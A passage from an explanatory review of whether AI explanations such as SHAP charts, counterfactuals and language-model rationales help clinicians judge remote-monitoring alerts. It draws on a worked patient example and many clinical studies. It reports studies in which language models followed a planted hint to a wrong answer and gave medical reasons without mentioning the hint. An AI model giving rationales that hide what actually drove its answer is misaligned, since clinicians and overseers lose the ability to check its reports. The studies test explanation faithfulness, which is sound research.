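f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ,

where f(x) is the model's score for this patient, φ₀ is the average score across a reference group of patients, and each φᵢ is the contribution of one input. For our patient the average is 10%, so

10 + 18 + 9 + 5 − 2 = 40%.

To find the contributions, the software starts from the average patient and puts in this patient's own values one at a time, recording how far the score moves. The order matters. Suppose that putting in her weight gain first adds 14 points and her low oxygen then adds another 13. In the reverse order, low oxygen adds 5 and weight gain adds 22, because the model scores the combination higher than the sum of its parts. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives (14 + 22) ÷ 2 = 18 for weight gain and (13 + 5) ÷ 2 = 9 for oxygen. Her heart rate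 and medication use, we can assume, move the score by the same amount in any order. In general,

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(S with i added) − v(S),

where S is the set of inputs already put in and v is the score using only those inputs. The number of combinations doubles with every additional input, so software for large models has to take shortcuts.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and proved that it is the only additive method with three properties. The contributions add up to the score, a missing input gets a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal.

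Suppose the woman's weight has not changed, but on Monday evening she bought a new scale that reads 1.3 kg heavier than the old one. With the right weight, her score would have been 10 + 5 + 5 − 2 = 18%, and there would have been no alert. The explanation of this false alert is still faithful, because the wrong reading did raise the model's score by the amount SHAP assigns to it.

The explanation may still help, because a nurse who can see that one input accounts for most of the score knows which reading to question first, though she would have to ask about the scale.

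A nurse who learns about the new scale might subtract 18 from 40 and conclude that the true score is 22%. It is actually 18%, because removing the weight gain also removes the extra points that the model added for weight gain and low oxygen together. If the service raised alerts at 20%, she would wrongly conclude that the alert was still warranted.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, list further limits. SHAP values describe associations the model has learned, not causes, so the −2 for steady medication use does not mean the tablets lowered her risk by two points. Patients who take their tablets reliably may differ in other ways, such as having someone at home to help. The "average" patient may not resemble anyone the clinic treats, and explanations can be unstable for patients near the boundary between categories, where the decision is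 often hardest.

Even the units can be confusing. In one example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the contributions add up to −0.19, which they describe as a risk about 36% lower than average. Both figures can be right, since 19 percentage points is about 36% of an average risk of 53%, but a nurse would need to know which one the screen was showing.

Their review also describes a case that favours explanations. A model had learned to predict a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma, who did well because doctors treated them aggressively. A faithful attribution would show asthma lowering the risk, which most clinicians would find absurd, so they would have a good reason to distrust the score. Unlike the error with the new scale, this mistake is in the model itself, and a clinician can recognise it from general medical knowledge.

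### Why two methods can explain one alert differently

Lundberg and Lee's proof assumes a method for scoring a patient when some inputs are left out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't specify which method to use, and that the choice affects the result.

A simpler model might use only weight gain, which raises the score from 10% to 28%. The patient has also reported swollen ankles, which this model doesn't use. In this example, every patient who gains this much weight reports swelling, and nobody else does. If the software changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone, weight gain gets all 18 points and swelling gets none. If it instead calculates the expected score when only the swelling is known, the result is already 28%, because every patient with swelling has also gained the weight. Swelling and weight gain then get 9 points each.

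Both calculations are correct. The first shows which inputs the model used, and the second shows which facts about the patient are informative about the score. If the scale is faulty, the nurse needs the first, because the second makes the alert seem to rest partly on symptoms the patient reported.

Real inputs often overlap in this way, and *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) lists correlated inputs among the reasons explanations of clinical models can differ or be wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods using eight models and four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and the researchers found that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) found that, for models built on health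 records, explanation methods could agree poorly on even the most influential inputs, or conflict with expert knowledge.

Clinicians seem less bothered than researchers when explanation methods disagree. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a hospital patient will set off an early-warning score. For one patient, the top factor from one explanation method was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the other method didn't include it among its three factors. For a second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The participants were largely untroubled by these differences, provided the alert itself was accurate. A senior doctor remarked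 that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion, and a senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, because it was up to staff to examine the patient.

That attitude makes sense when staff are going to examine the patient anyway. But both alerts that Rahman and colleagues showed were correct, and a nurse reading a real alert does not yet know whether it is correct. If she hopes to find out from the explanation, it matters a great deal whether another method would have shown her different factors.

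### Why a written rationale may not give the real reason

A sentence or two of plain English is easier to take in than a chart. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) argues that a ranked list of variables does not give clinicians the account of the illness they use to check a prediction. Language models can write such accounts, but in many systems the model that writes the explanation is not the model that produced the score.

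In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), a prediction model estimates whether an intensive care patient will die. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the estimate, a list of the factors that mattered most and 48 hours of readings, and is told to write the explanation as an intensive care physician. The explanation can be faithful to the prediction model only if the list is, and the language model can also mention anything else it finds in the readings, including links that played no part in the prediction.

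The prompt used in *TRIAGE* (2026) shows how easily a language model can justify a given conclusion. It tells the model to assume that an intensive care patient will die and to list only the features that support this. To get the case for each side, the researchers also run the prompt for the same patient with survival as the assumed outcome. The prompt allows a blank answer where there is no support. But a nurse who saw only one list could find every detail accurate and not know that the opposite case existed.

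Two studies suggest that the problem is no smaller when one language model both makes the judgment and explains it, as Sentinel does. But both studies used medical exam questions instead of patients' readings, and the models they tested are older than the one behind Sentinel.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) put 100 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then blacked out the material behind one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) asked six other models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions, then removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed 23.3% of the time. On average, pairs of models gave the same answer to 81% of the questions,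 but the concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%.

These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Our patient's heart rate added 5 points to her score, but without it she would still have scored 35% and triggered an alert. Her heart rate would therefore appear irrelevant in a test that counts only changed outcomes. The same effect could explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They call this a paradox and suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a question that a model gets right may contain several clues that each point to the answer, so that removing any one changes nothing. Bolla and colleagues describe the test as a measure of behaviour that cannot reveal a model's internal workings.

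A further experiment by Afolabi and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the cause of the answer is known. They added a hint to each question stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, and gave medical reasons instead. In a patient's record, an earlier note such as "probably just her new scale" might act as a similar hint. A language model could lower its rating because of the note, then cite her stable blood pressure in its rationale instead.

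A service can assume that SHAP explanations are faithful in a narrow sense, as long as it knows which version of SHAP it has installed and what that version measures. Whether written rationales are faithful is an open question in each system, and reading them cannot settle it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so researchers have to test for faithfulness separately.

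### Whether clinicians understand explanations in the time they have

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) is the study closest to remote monitoring. Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of imminent decompensation, when a failing heart can no longer meet the body's needs and fluid builds rapidly. In the planned system, a skin patch will measure seven substances in the blood of patients at home. The patch was not ready, so they trained the model on 173 sets of hospital laboratory results from 118 patients. Each participant saw one patient's prediction explained by SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors, with a short introduction to each method.

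The SHAP explanation was a bar chart, which most participants found quick to read once someone had told them the units. Seven were unsure at some point what a SHAP value meant.

The counterfactuals caused more serious trouble. They appeared as a table with three rows, each showing a different set of blood values that would have lowered the predicted risk. Six participants at first read the rows as successive measurements of the patient. Others took the table as a guide to treatment. One cardiologist said it showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue to lower the patient's risk". Another saw the danger in this, because one row paired a lower risk with a higher level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and a doctor might respond by giving an unnecessary transfusion.

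A counterfactual describes what would change the model's score, not what would help the patient. Some of the values in the table were markers of heart strain that doctors cannot alter directly. Reading a counterfactual as treatment advice could also harm the woman with the new scale. According to her counterfactual, there would have been no alert without the weight gain, so a nurse might raise her diuretic dose to lower her weight. Because she has no extra fluid to lose, the drug could dehydrate her.

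These misunderstandings emerged in interviews. Ratings would probably have missed them, since 12 of the 15 participants also said that the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction. The larger study by Brown and colleagues may have this problem, because it asked 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems to rate explanations of hospital deterioration alerts but didn't check whether they had understood them correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average agreement that an explanation was understandable was 0.88 for attribution, 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. One attribution chart showed that extra oxygen raised a patient's risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input did, and probably few nurses could turn that into a judgment about the patient.

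The premise also depends on time. Participants took an average of 48 minutes to complete the survey by Brown and colleagues, which covered five patients, and the interviews by Haas and colleagues took about half an hour to cover one patient. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, timed two doctors who thought aloud while judging whether Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. The doctors spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on an explanation in the form of a decision tree. At 17 seconds each, reading explanations for the 700 morning alerts at the larger Dutch hospital would add more than three hours of work, but this is a rough estimate at best because it relies on timings from two doctors who were talking as they read.

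Shorter explanations are the obvious remedy, and 30 of the 39 clinicians in Brown and colleagues' study preferred to see only the few most important factors. But shorter explanations are less faithful to the model. If our patient's nurse sees only the top two contributions, they take the score from 10% to 37%, which is close enough to the full score of 40%. The model that Brown and colleagues explained has 55 inputs measured at many points in time, so the part left out could be much larger. An extra bar labelled "everything else" would at least show how much is missing.

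Nurses could also open explanations only when they need them. Clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues said that explanations were most useful in complex cases, and seven of the 14 wanted them to be simple, concise and optional. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less as clinicians gain experience with it. The evidence that explanations come to matter less is weak. The researchers interviewed each person once, about a prototype, so they could not observe anyone's needs changing over time, and only two participants said that a clinician's level of experience affects the need for explanations. Eleven did say that trust in a tool comes from repeated use and accurate predictions.

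If that is right, nurses would read explanations carefully in the first weeks and rarely afterwards. This would save time on routine alerts, but an error like the one with the new scale can occur in any week and looks like a routine alert.

### Why preferring an explanation does not mean deciding better

Clinicians fairly consistently prefer attribution explanations such as SHAP. In the study by Haas and colleagues, 12 of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first and ten ranked Anchors last, mostly because they learned nothing new from a rule with two laboratory values. Eight wanted to combine types, for instance with SHAP on the screen by default and counterfactuals one click away. Attribution also did best in the study by Brown and colleagues, although its lead in trust and understanding was no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type overall at the end. Physicians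 in that study valued explanations more after trying them, but nurses, who usually work through the list of alerts in remote monitoring, did not. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to change.

Written rationales are popular when the data are clinical notes. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians compared them with highlighted text and with examples of similar patients. Rationales received the most positive comments, and 15 participants described them as accurate. Twenty-one complained that one highlighting method picked out irrelevant words. Clinicians can judge whether a rationale is medically accurate, but they cannot see whether it matches the model's calculation. The irrelevant highlights may have come from a poor highlighting method, or they may have correctly shown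 that the model was using irrelevant words.

One thing clinicians like in an explanation is agreement with what they already think. Ten participants in the study by Haas and colleagues said the SHAP chart matched their clinical reasoning, and one said its top factor was the one they would have guessed. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers cared about making the model interpretable and the clinicians looked for clinical plausibility. Wanting plausibility is reasonable, but it works against using explanations to catch the model's mistakes. When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation will sometimes look strange, as with the asthma patients, and people who rate explanations by how sensible they look will give it a lower rating.

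The study by Bergomi and colleagues shows that doctors can prefer one kind of explanation and still accept many wrong predictions. Ten doctors each reviewed ten Covid-19 patients, with a prediction of whether each patient needed hospital or home care. Each prediction was explained in three ways, and the doctors liked SHAP best. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, judged by where the patients had been treated, and the doctors knew that some were wrong. Across the 100 reviews, they agreed with the prediction 86% of the time. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

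This shows that doctors can like an explanation, rate it as helpful for their decision and still go along with most of the wrong predictions. It does not prove that the explanations misled them, because there was no comparison group without explanations, nobody recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the predictions, and the cases the predictions got wrong may have been borderline ones in which either choice was defensible.

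Among the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, only two measured reliance on the AI, and only one measured whether the explanation gave the model's actual reasons. More of them measured trust (29 studies) or how well people performed the task with the system (23 studies).

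## Whether explanations change decisions beyond the risk score

A nurse can like an explanation, understand it and still make the decision she would have made from the risk score alone. The third premise in the argument for explanations is that adding them to a score changes clinicians' judgments more than the score alone does. Experiments have tested this premise in intensive care, image diagnosis and online tasks, but none of those described here used readings sent from patients' homes.

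### Why an experiment needs three groups

Suppose nurses judging 100 alerts get 70 right without AI, 80 with a risk score, and 81 with the score and an explanation. The score adds ten correct judgments and the explanation adds one, but researchers who compared only "no AI" with "score and explanation" would find a gain of 11 and might well credit it to the explanation.

Recent studies still lack a group that sees a tool's answers without its explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians were right 70.8% of the time when they first answered on their own, and 82.6% of the time after they saw the tool's answers and citations. Nobody saw the answers without the citations, so it is unknown how much the citations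 contributed. Their contribution may be small, because the tool was right about seven times in eight on the 192 questions that three physicians each reviewed. A physician who copied its answers without opening a citation would probably have done at least as well as the physicians who saw both.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) also does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Eight clinicians were right in 72.5% of cases with the copilot and 62.5% without it. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance, but a larger sample would not have shown whether the explanation contributed to it.

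The group without AI also matters because clinicians might triage alerts better when the risk score comes with an explanation than when it appears alone, yet still triage worse than they would without AI.

The order of the conditions can also distort a study's results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians worked first without AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. They therefore saw the explanations last, when they were most practised and perhaps most tired. Researchers can avoid this problem by mixing the conditions, showing each patient with an explanation to some clinicians and without one to others.

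### Measuring how far a clinician moves

When clinicians give a number before and after seeing the AI's number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

A clinician who first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 20% and 1 if she had adopted the AI's 60%. A negative weight means she moved away from the AI's estimate, and a weight above 1 means she went past it. If the explanation influences clinicians beyond the effect of the score, those who see both should have a different average weight from those who see only the score.

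The measure is undefined when the clinician's initial estimate equals the AI's, and erratic when the two are close. A clinician who moves from 58% to 61% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60% has a weight of 1.5, although she has hardly changed her mind.

A nurse can also give the AI's estimate a large weight without changing what she does. The thresholds worked out earlier were 5% for a phone call and 50% for sending an ambulance without calling first, so she would phone the patient whether she put the risk at 20% or 40%. But if she started at 3%, saw an AI estimate of 33% and moved to 6%, she would make a call she would otherwise have skipped, even though her weight was only 0.1.

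An explanation can change how a nurse handles an alert without changing her estimate of the patient's risk. She may still put the risk at 40% but feel surer of it, and so close the alert without asking a colleague. Or she may reach the same estimate in half the time. Researchers therefore have to record confidence and speed separately from the risk estimate.

### Two experiments in intensive care

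In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 physicians in Vienna to assess 59 critically ill patients from their paper records. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI estimate, reviewed the record again and gave a final estimate. The physicians believed they were working with two AI systems, only one of which explained its estimates. But both systems gave the same estimate for a given patient, and the physician saw one of them at random.

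The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. At those weights, a clinician who starts at 20% and sees an estimate of 60% would end at 34% without the explanation and about 32% with it. Laxar and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the advice more influential.

These medians describe few individual decisions. In 30% of cases the physicians kept their original estimate, and in the rest the median weight was 0.5, so they tended either to ignore the AI or to meet it roughly halfway. The figures may also overstate the AI's influence. Laxar and colleagues limited the weights to between 0 and 1, so if a physician changed an estimate just from rereading the record, a move towards the AI's number could raise the average, but a move away could not count as a negative weight. This affects both systems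 equally, so the comparison between them still holds.

The physicians' opinions of the two systems were much further apart. Months later, the researchers asked them how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the explaining system a median of 7 out of 10 and the other a median of 4. A hospital that relied on such a survey would conclude that explanations had made a big difference.

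However, the explanation was a mock-up chart of influential factors, some of them fictional, with randomly generated values. The experiment therefore tests whether seeing an explanation makes physicians follow the advice, and it can't show how a faithful explanation would affect them. Physicians rightly questioned some of the factors.

The other large experiment of that year used real explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive care doctors to set the rates of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Each doctor saw some patients with no help, some with the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, some with an AI's recommended doses, and some with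 the AI's doses and an explanation. The AI recommended doses rather than giving a risk score, but the design has all three necessary groups, and different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions.

Doctors who saw the AI's doses prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors with no help. When doctors also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. For the vasopressor, the difference was the same with and without an explanation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, and those who rated the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely.

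The shift is a cruder measure than weight of advice, because Nagendran and colleagues counted changes in either direction. A doctor who moved away from the AI's suggestion would add to the shift as much as one who followed it.

The explanation also did not show why the recommended dose was right, which is what a doctor would most want to know. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient most resembled the average member of the group, which only helps to show why the AI put the patient there. Several doctors commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible.

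### Why decisions may be faster with an explanation

An explanation could change how long decisions take without changing the decisions much. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 doctors, nurses and other staff to judge ten invented patients who had both cancer and Covid-19. A tool called CORONET recommended admitting each patient or sending them home. For the first five patients, participants saw the recommendation and a severity score from 0 to 3. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot that placed the patient among earlier patients, including some for whom the tool had been wrong. Nobody judged patients without the tool, so the study compares only two of the three conditions.

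Explanations did not significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the tool worked. The time participants took depended on whether they agreed with the tool.

| Participant's decision | Median time with score only | Median time with score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

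The ten-second saving when participants agreed was statistically significant, but the extra 23 seconds when they disagreed was not.

The explanation might have saved time by making checking easier. A clinician who suspects that low oxygen is the main problem can quickly see that the tool gives it the most weight, and need not search the blood results for another cause. If so, the saving is beneficial. At the Dutch hospital with 700 alerts a morning, saving ten seconds per alert would free nearly two hours.

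Participants might also have saved time by checking less, because an explanation that matched their first impression reassured them. The 38 seconds had to cover the patient's history, vital signs, blood tests, score and two extra charts. Bergomi and colleagues found that a SHAP chart alone took about 17 seconds. At that pace, participants would have had about 20 seconds left for everything else, so many of them probably skimmed either the charts or the patient's data.

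Wysocki and colleagues favour this second interpretation in their results, where a heading attributes the quicker decisions to over-reliance. In their discussion they concede that participants may have lost interest or become more fluent at the task, and that they could not rule out either from the questionnaire. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, with the explained cases last, and nine of the 23 participants spent less than six minutes on all ten patients. But practice and boredom should also have sped up the decisions in which participants disagreed with the tool, and those seem to have become slower.

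The errors do not show whether explanations led participants to check less. The researchers had planted one wrong recommendation in each half, and 15 participants followed the one shown without an explanation, compared with 11 for the one shown with an explanation. If explanations had reduced checking, the difference should have gone the other way, but the two patients had different illnesses, and one error may have been easier to spot. A better test would put the cases in random order, show each wrong recommendation with and without an explanation, and record which parts of the patient's record participants opened. Without such a test, shorter decision times are not evidence that explanations make triage more efficient.

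### When people read explanations

People need to read an explanation for it to inform their decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 members of the public to predict online whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. They spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

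The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Participants who spent only a few seconds on a case were as accurate as slower ones, so they weren't just clicking through. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read on.

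Clinicians seem to behave similarly. When shown explanations, participants in the CORONET study took less than half as long when they agreed with the tool as when they disagreed. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, expected to click on an explanation only if the AI's risk rating differed from their own impression of the patient.

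But clinicians who pay closer attention to the AI do not always pay closer attention to its explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each type of explanation drew about 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

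Reading explanations only after a disagreement saves a nurse time, but it fails when she and the AI make the same mistake. If both mistake the new scale's reading for a sign of fluid retention, they agree, so she never opens the explanation.

The habit also requires her to have an opinion before she sees the score. In a monitoring service, the score often brings the patient to her attention, so she may have no first impression of her own to compare it with.

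### Experiments since 2024

The results of later experiments have mostly matched those from 2023, with one clear exception. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first without AI, then with the AI's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with the AI's training images.

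| Measure in Nicolson and colleagues | No AI | AI estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The AI's estimate cut the average error by about a third. Adding an explanation had no statistically significant further effect on error or weight of advice, and it did not significantly slow participants. Explanations made participants slightly more confident, a change that weight of advice does not measure.

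Individual participants changed by large amounts in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted which participants would do better with explanations. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful had improved more. This contradicts the prescribing study, where ratings of usefulness were unrelated to behaviour.

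More explanation can also make decisions worse. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast images without AI and then with four versions of an AI tool, each with more information than the last. Clinicians did better with all four versions than without AI. Adding probabilities to the bare diagnosis did not change accuracy, but also marking the tumour's location lowered it by about 7 percentage points. The fullest version, which added high- and low-confidence outlines, also slowed decisions. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may account for part of the decline.

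The trade publication HospiMedica described a similar result for skin images in *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper. Clinicians in that study performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses without AI, with the AI's dose, and with its dose and an explanation. Their accuracy improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

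Skin cancer diagnosis is the exception. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI gave explanations than when it didn't. The gain is real but small, roughly one more correct image for every two dermatologists.

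The explanations in the 2023 melanoma paper may have worked because dermatologists could check them against the image. The system looks for features dermatologists already use, diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, and then names each one and outlines it on the image. An explanation of the new scale's false alert gives the nurse no comparable way to spot the error, because the weight gain does appear in the data.

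A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse with AI that gave explanations than with AI that gave none. This count is not weighted by study size or quality, but it rules out the claims that explanations always help or never do.

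### Why the null results may be misleading

Explanations may add nothing because of a ceiling effect, in which the score alone has already moved clinicians as far as they will go. Nagendran and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the result of their prescribing study. Two of the sonographers were certainly at the ceiling, since they agreed with the AI on every image before they had seen any explanations. A ceiling effect fits the Vienna experiment less well, because a median weight of about a third left physicians plenty of room to move closer to the AI.

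Small samples are a more serious problem. A rough calculation from Nicolson and colleagues' reported averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in weight of advice from about −0.16 to +0.28. For a clinician who first estimates a 20% risk and then sees a score of 60%, explanations might lower the final estimate by 6 percentage points or raise it by 11. A change of 11 points could easily alter what a nurse does, so ten participants were too few to show that explanations have no effect. The Vienna study was much larger, with 1,888 assessments, but Laxar and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference in weight of 0.2, or 8 points for the same clinician.

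Weak explanations probably account for more of the null results. One of the large 2023 experiments used random values, and the other explained how the AI grouped patients instead of why it chose a dose. Better presentation alone might also help. Spillner and colleagues gave the same type of information in three formats. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Coloured highlighting had no significant effect. But these estimates are very imprecise (the interval for written explanations runs from about 2 to 22), and the written explanations and bar charts were tested in a second round with a different AI model.

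The effect of an explanation may also depend on the clinician's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. An explanation might therefore help a nurse in her first month of monitoring but not a heart failure specialist.

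An average can also stay the same because an explanation has two opposite effects. For example, half of a service's alerts might be wrong, and nurses who see only the score might give every alert a weight of 0.5. If an explanation led them to give correct alerts a weight of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3, the average would still be 0.5, even though the explanation had helped them distinguish correct alerts from wrong ones. The average would also be 0.5 if those weights were reversed, but patients would be worse off.

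## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong alerts

The fourth premise in the argument for explanations is that they move clinicians to reject wrong alerts more than right ones. Explanations might instead make nurses trust every alert a little more, which would change many decisions without protecting patients from the AI's mistakes. Researchers can test the premise only if they know which alerts were wrong and analyze those separately.

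Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, writes that appropriate reliance requires accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance can lead to overtriage, when a nurse follows a false alert and makes a needless call, or to undertriage, when a nurse follows a falsely low score and misses a patient who needed help.

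A clinician can agree with a wrong AI output without having relied on it. For example, some nurses would mistake a higher reading from a patient's new scale for fluid retention even without the AI. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore need either each clinician's own answer before they see the AI's, or a comparison group that works without AI.

### How accuracy can rise while clinicians catch fewer errors

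Suppose an AI rates whether each of 100 patients needs attention today, and 80 of its ratings are right. A nurse who sees only the risk score follows 90% of the right ratings and 60% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, she follows 95% of the right ratings and 72% of the wrong ones. When she rejects a rating, she does the opposite, so rejecting a wrong rating gives a correct decision.

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
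|---|---|---|
| Right ratings followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong ratings rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 81.6 |

With the explanation, the nurse caught 28% of the AI's errors instead of 40%. Her overall accuracy still rose because the explanation made her follow the AI more in general, and most of the AI's ratings were right. A study that reported only accuracy would therefore count the explanation as a success.

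With a less accurate AI, the explanation would not have increased the share of correct decisions. If *a* is the share of the AI's ratings that are right, the change is 0.05*a* − 0.12(1 − *a*), which is positive only when *a* is above 0.12 ÷ 0.17, or about 71%.

Tajima gives a formula that shows how little average accuracy reveals about catching errors:

error rate = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − *p*c).

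Here R is the share of outputs the clinician follows, A is the AI's accuracy and *p*c is the clinician's own accuracy. The formula assumes that she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, so she follows both equally often. Even so, if the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, raising R from 50% to 90% cuts her error rate from 25% to 21%. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy just by persuading clinicians to defer to a system that is more accurate than they are.

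Counting correct decisions also ignores how harmful each mistake is. On the earlier list of 70 alerts, about 11 were real. If the nurse followed right and wrong alerts at the rates above, the explanation would reduce her correct decisions from about 33 to 27, because she would make seven more needless calls. But she would also dismiss fewer real alerts, about one every two days instead of one a day. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless call, the explanation is still worth having. It is much harder to justify for falsely low scores, because each extra error she follows means that a patient who needs a call doesn't get one.

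### Nursing students and a misleading risk score

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran the largest experiment close to remote monitoring, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) calls the task a remote patient-monitoring scenario, but the ten patients were past intensive care cases. They were sicker than most people monitored at home, and the participants had laboratory results that a monitoring nurse would rarely get on the same morning.

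For each patient, participants saw a chart of vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age. They rated their concern on a scale up to 10. They did this under four conditions:

- no help from AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
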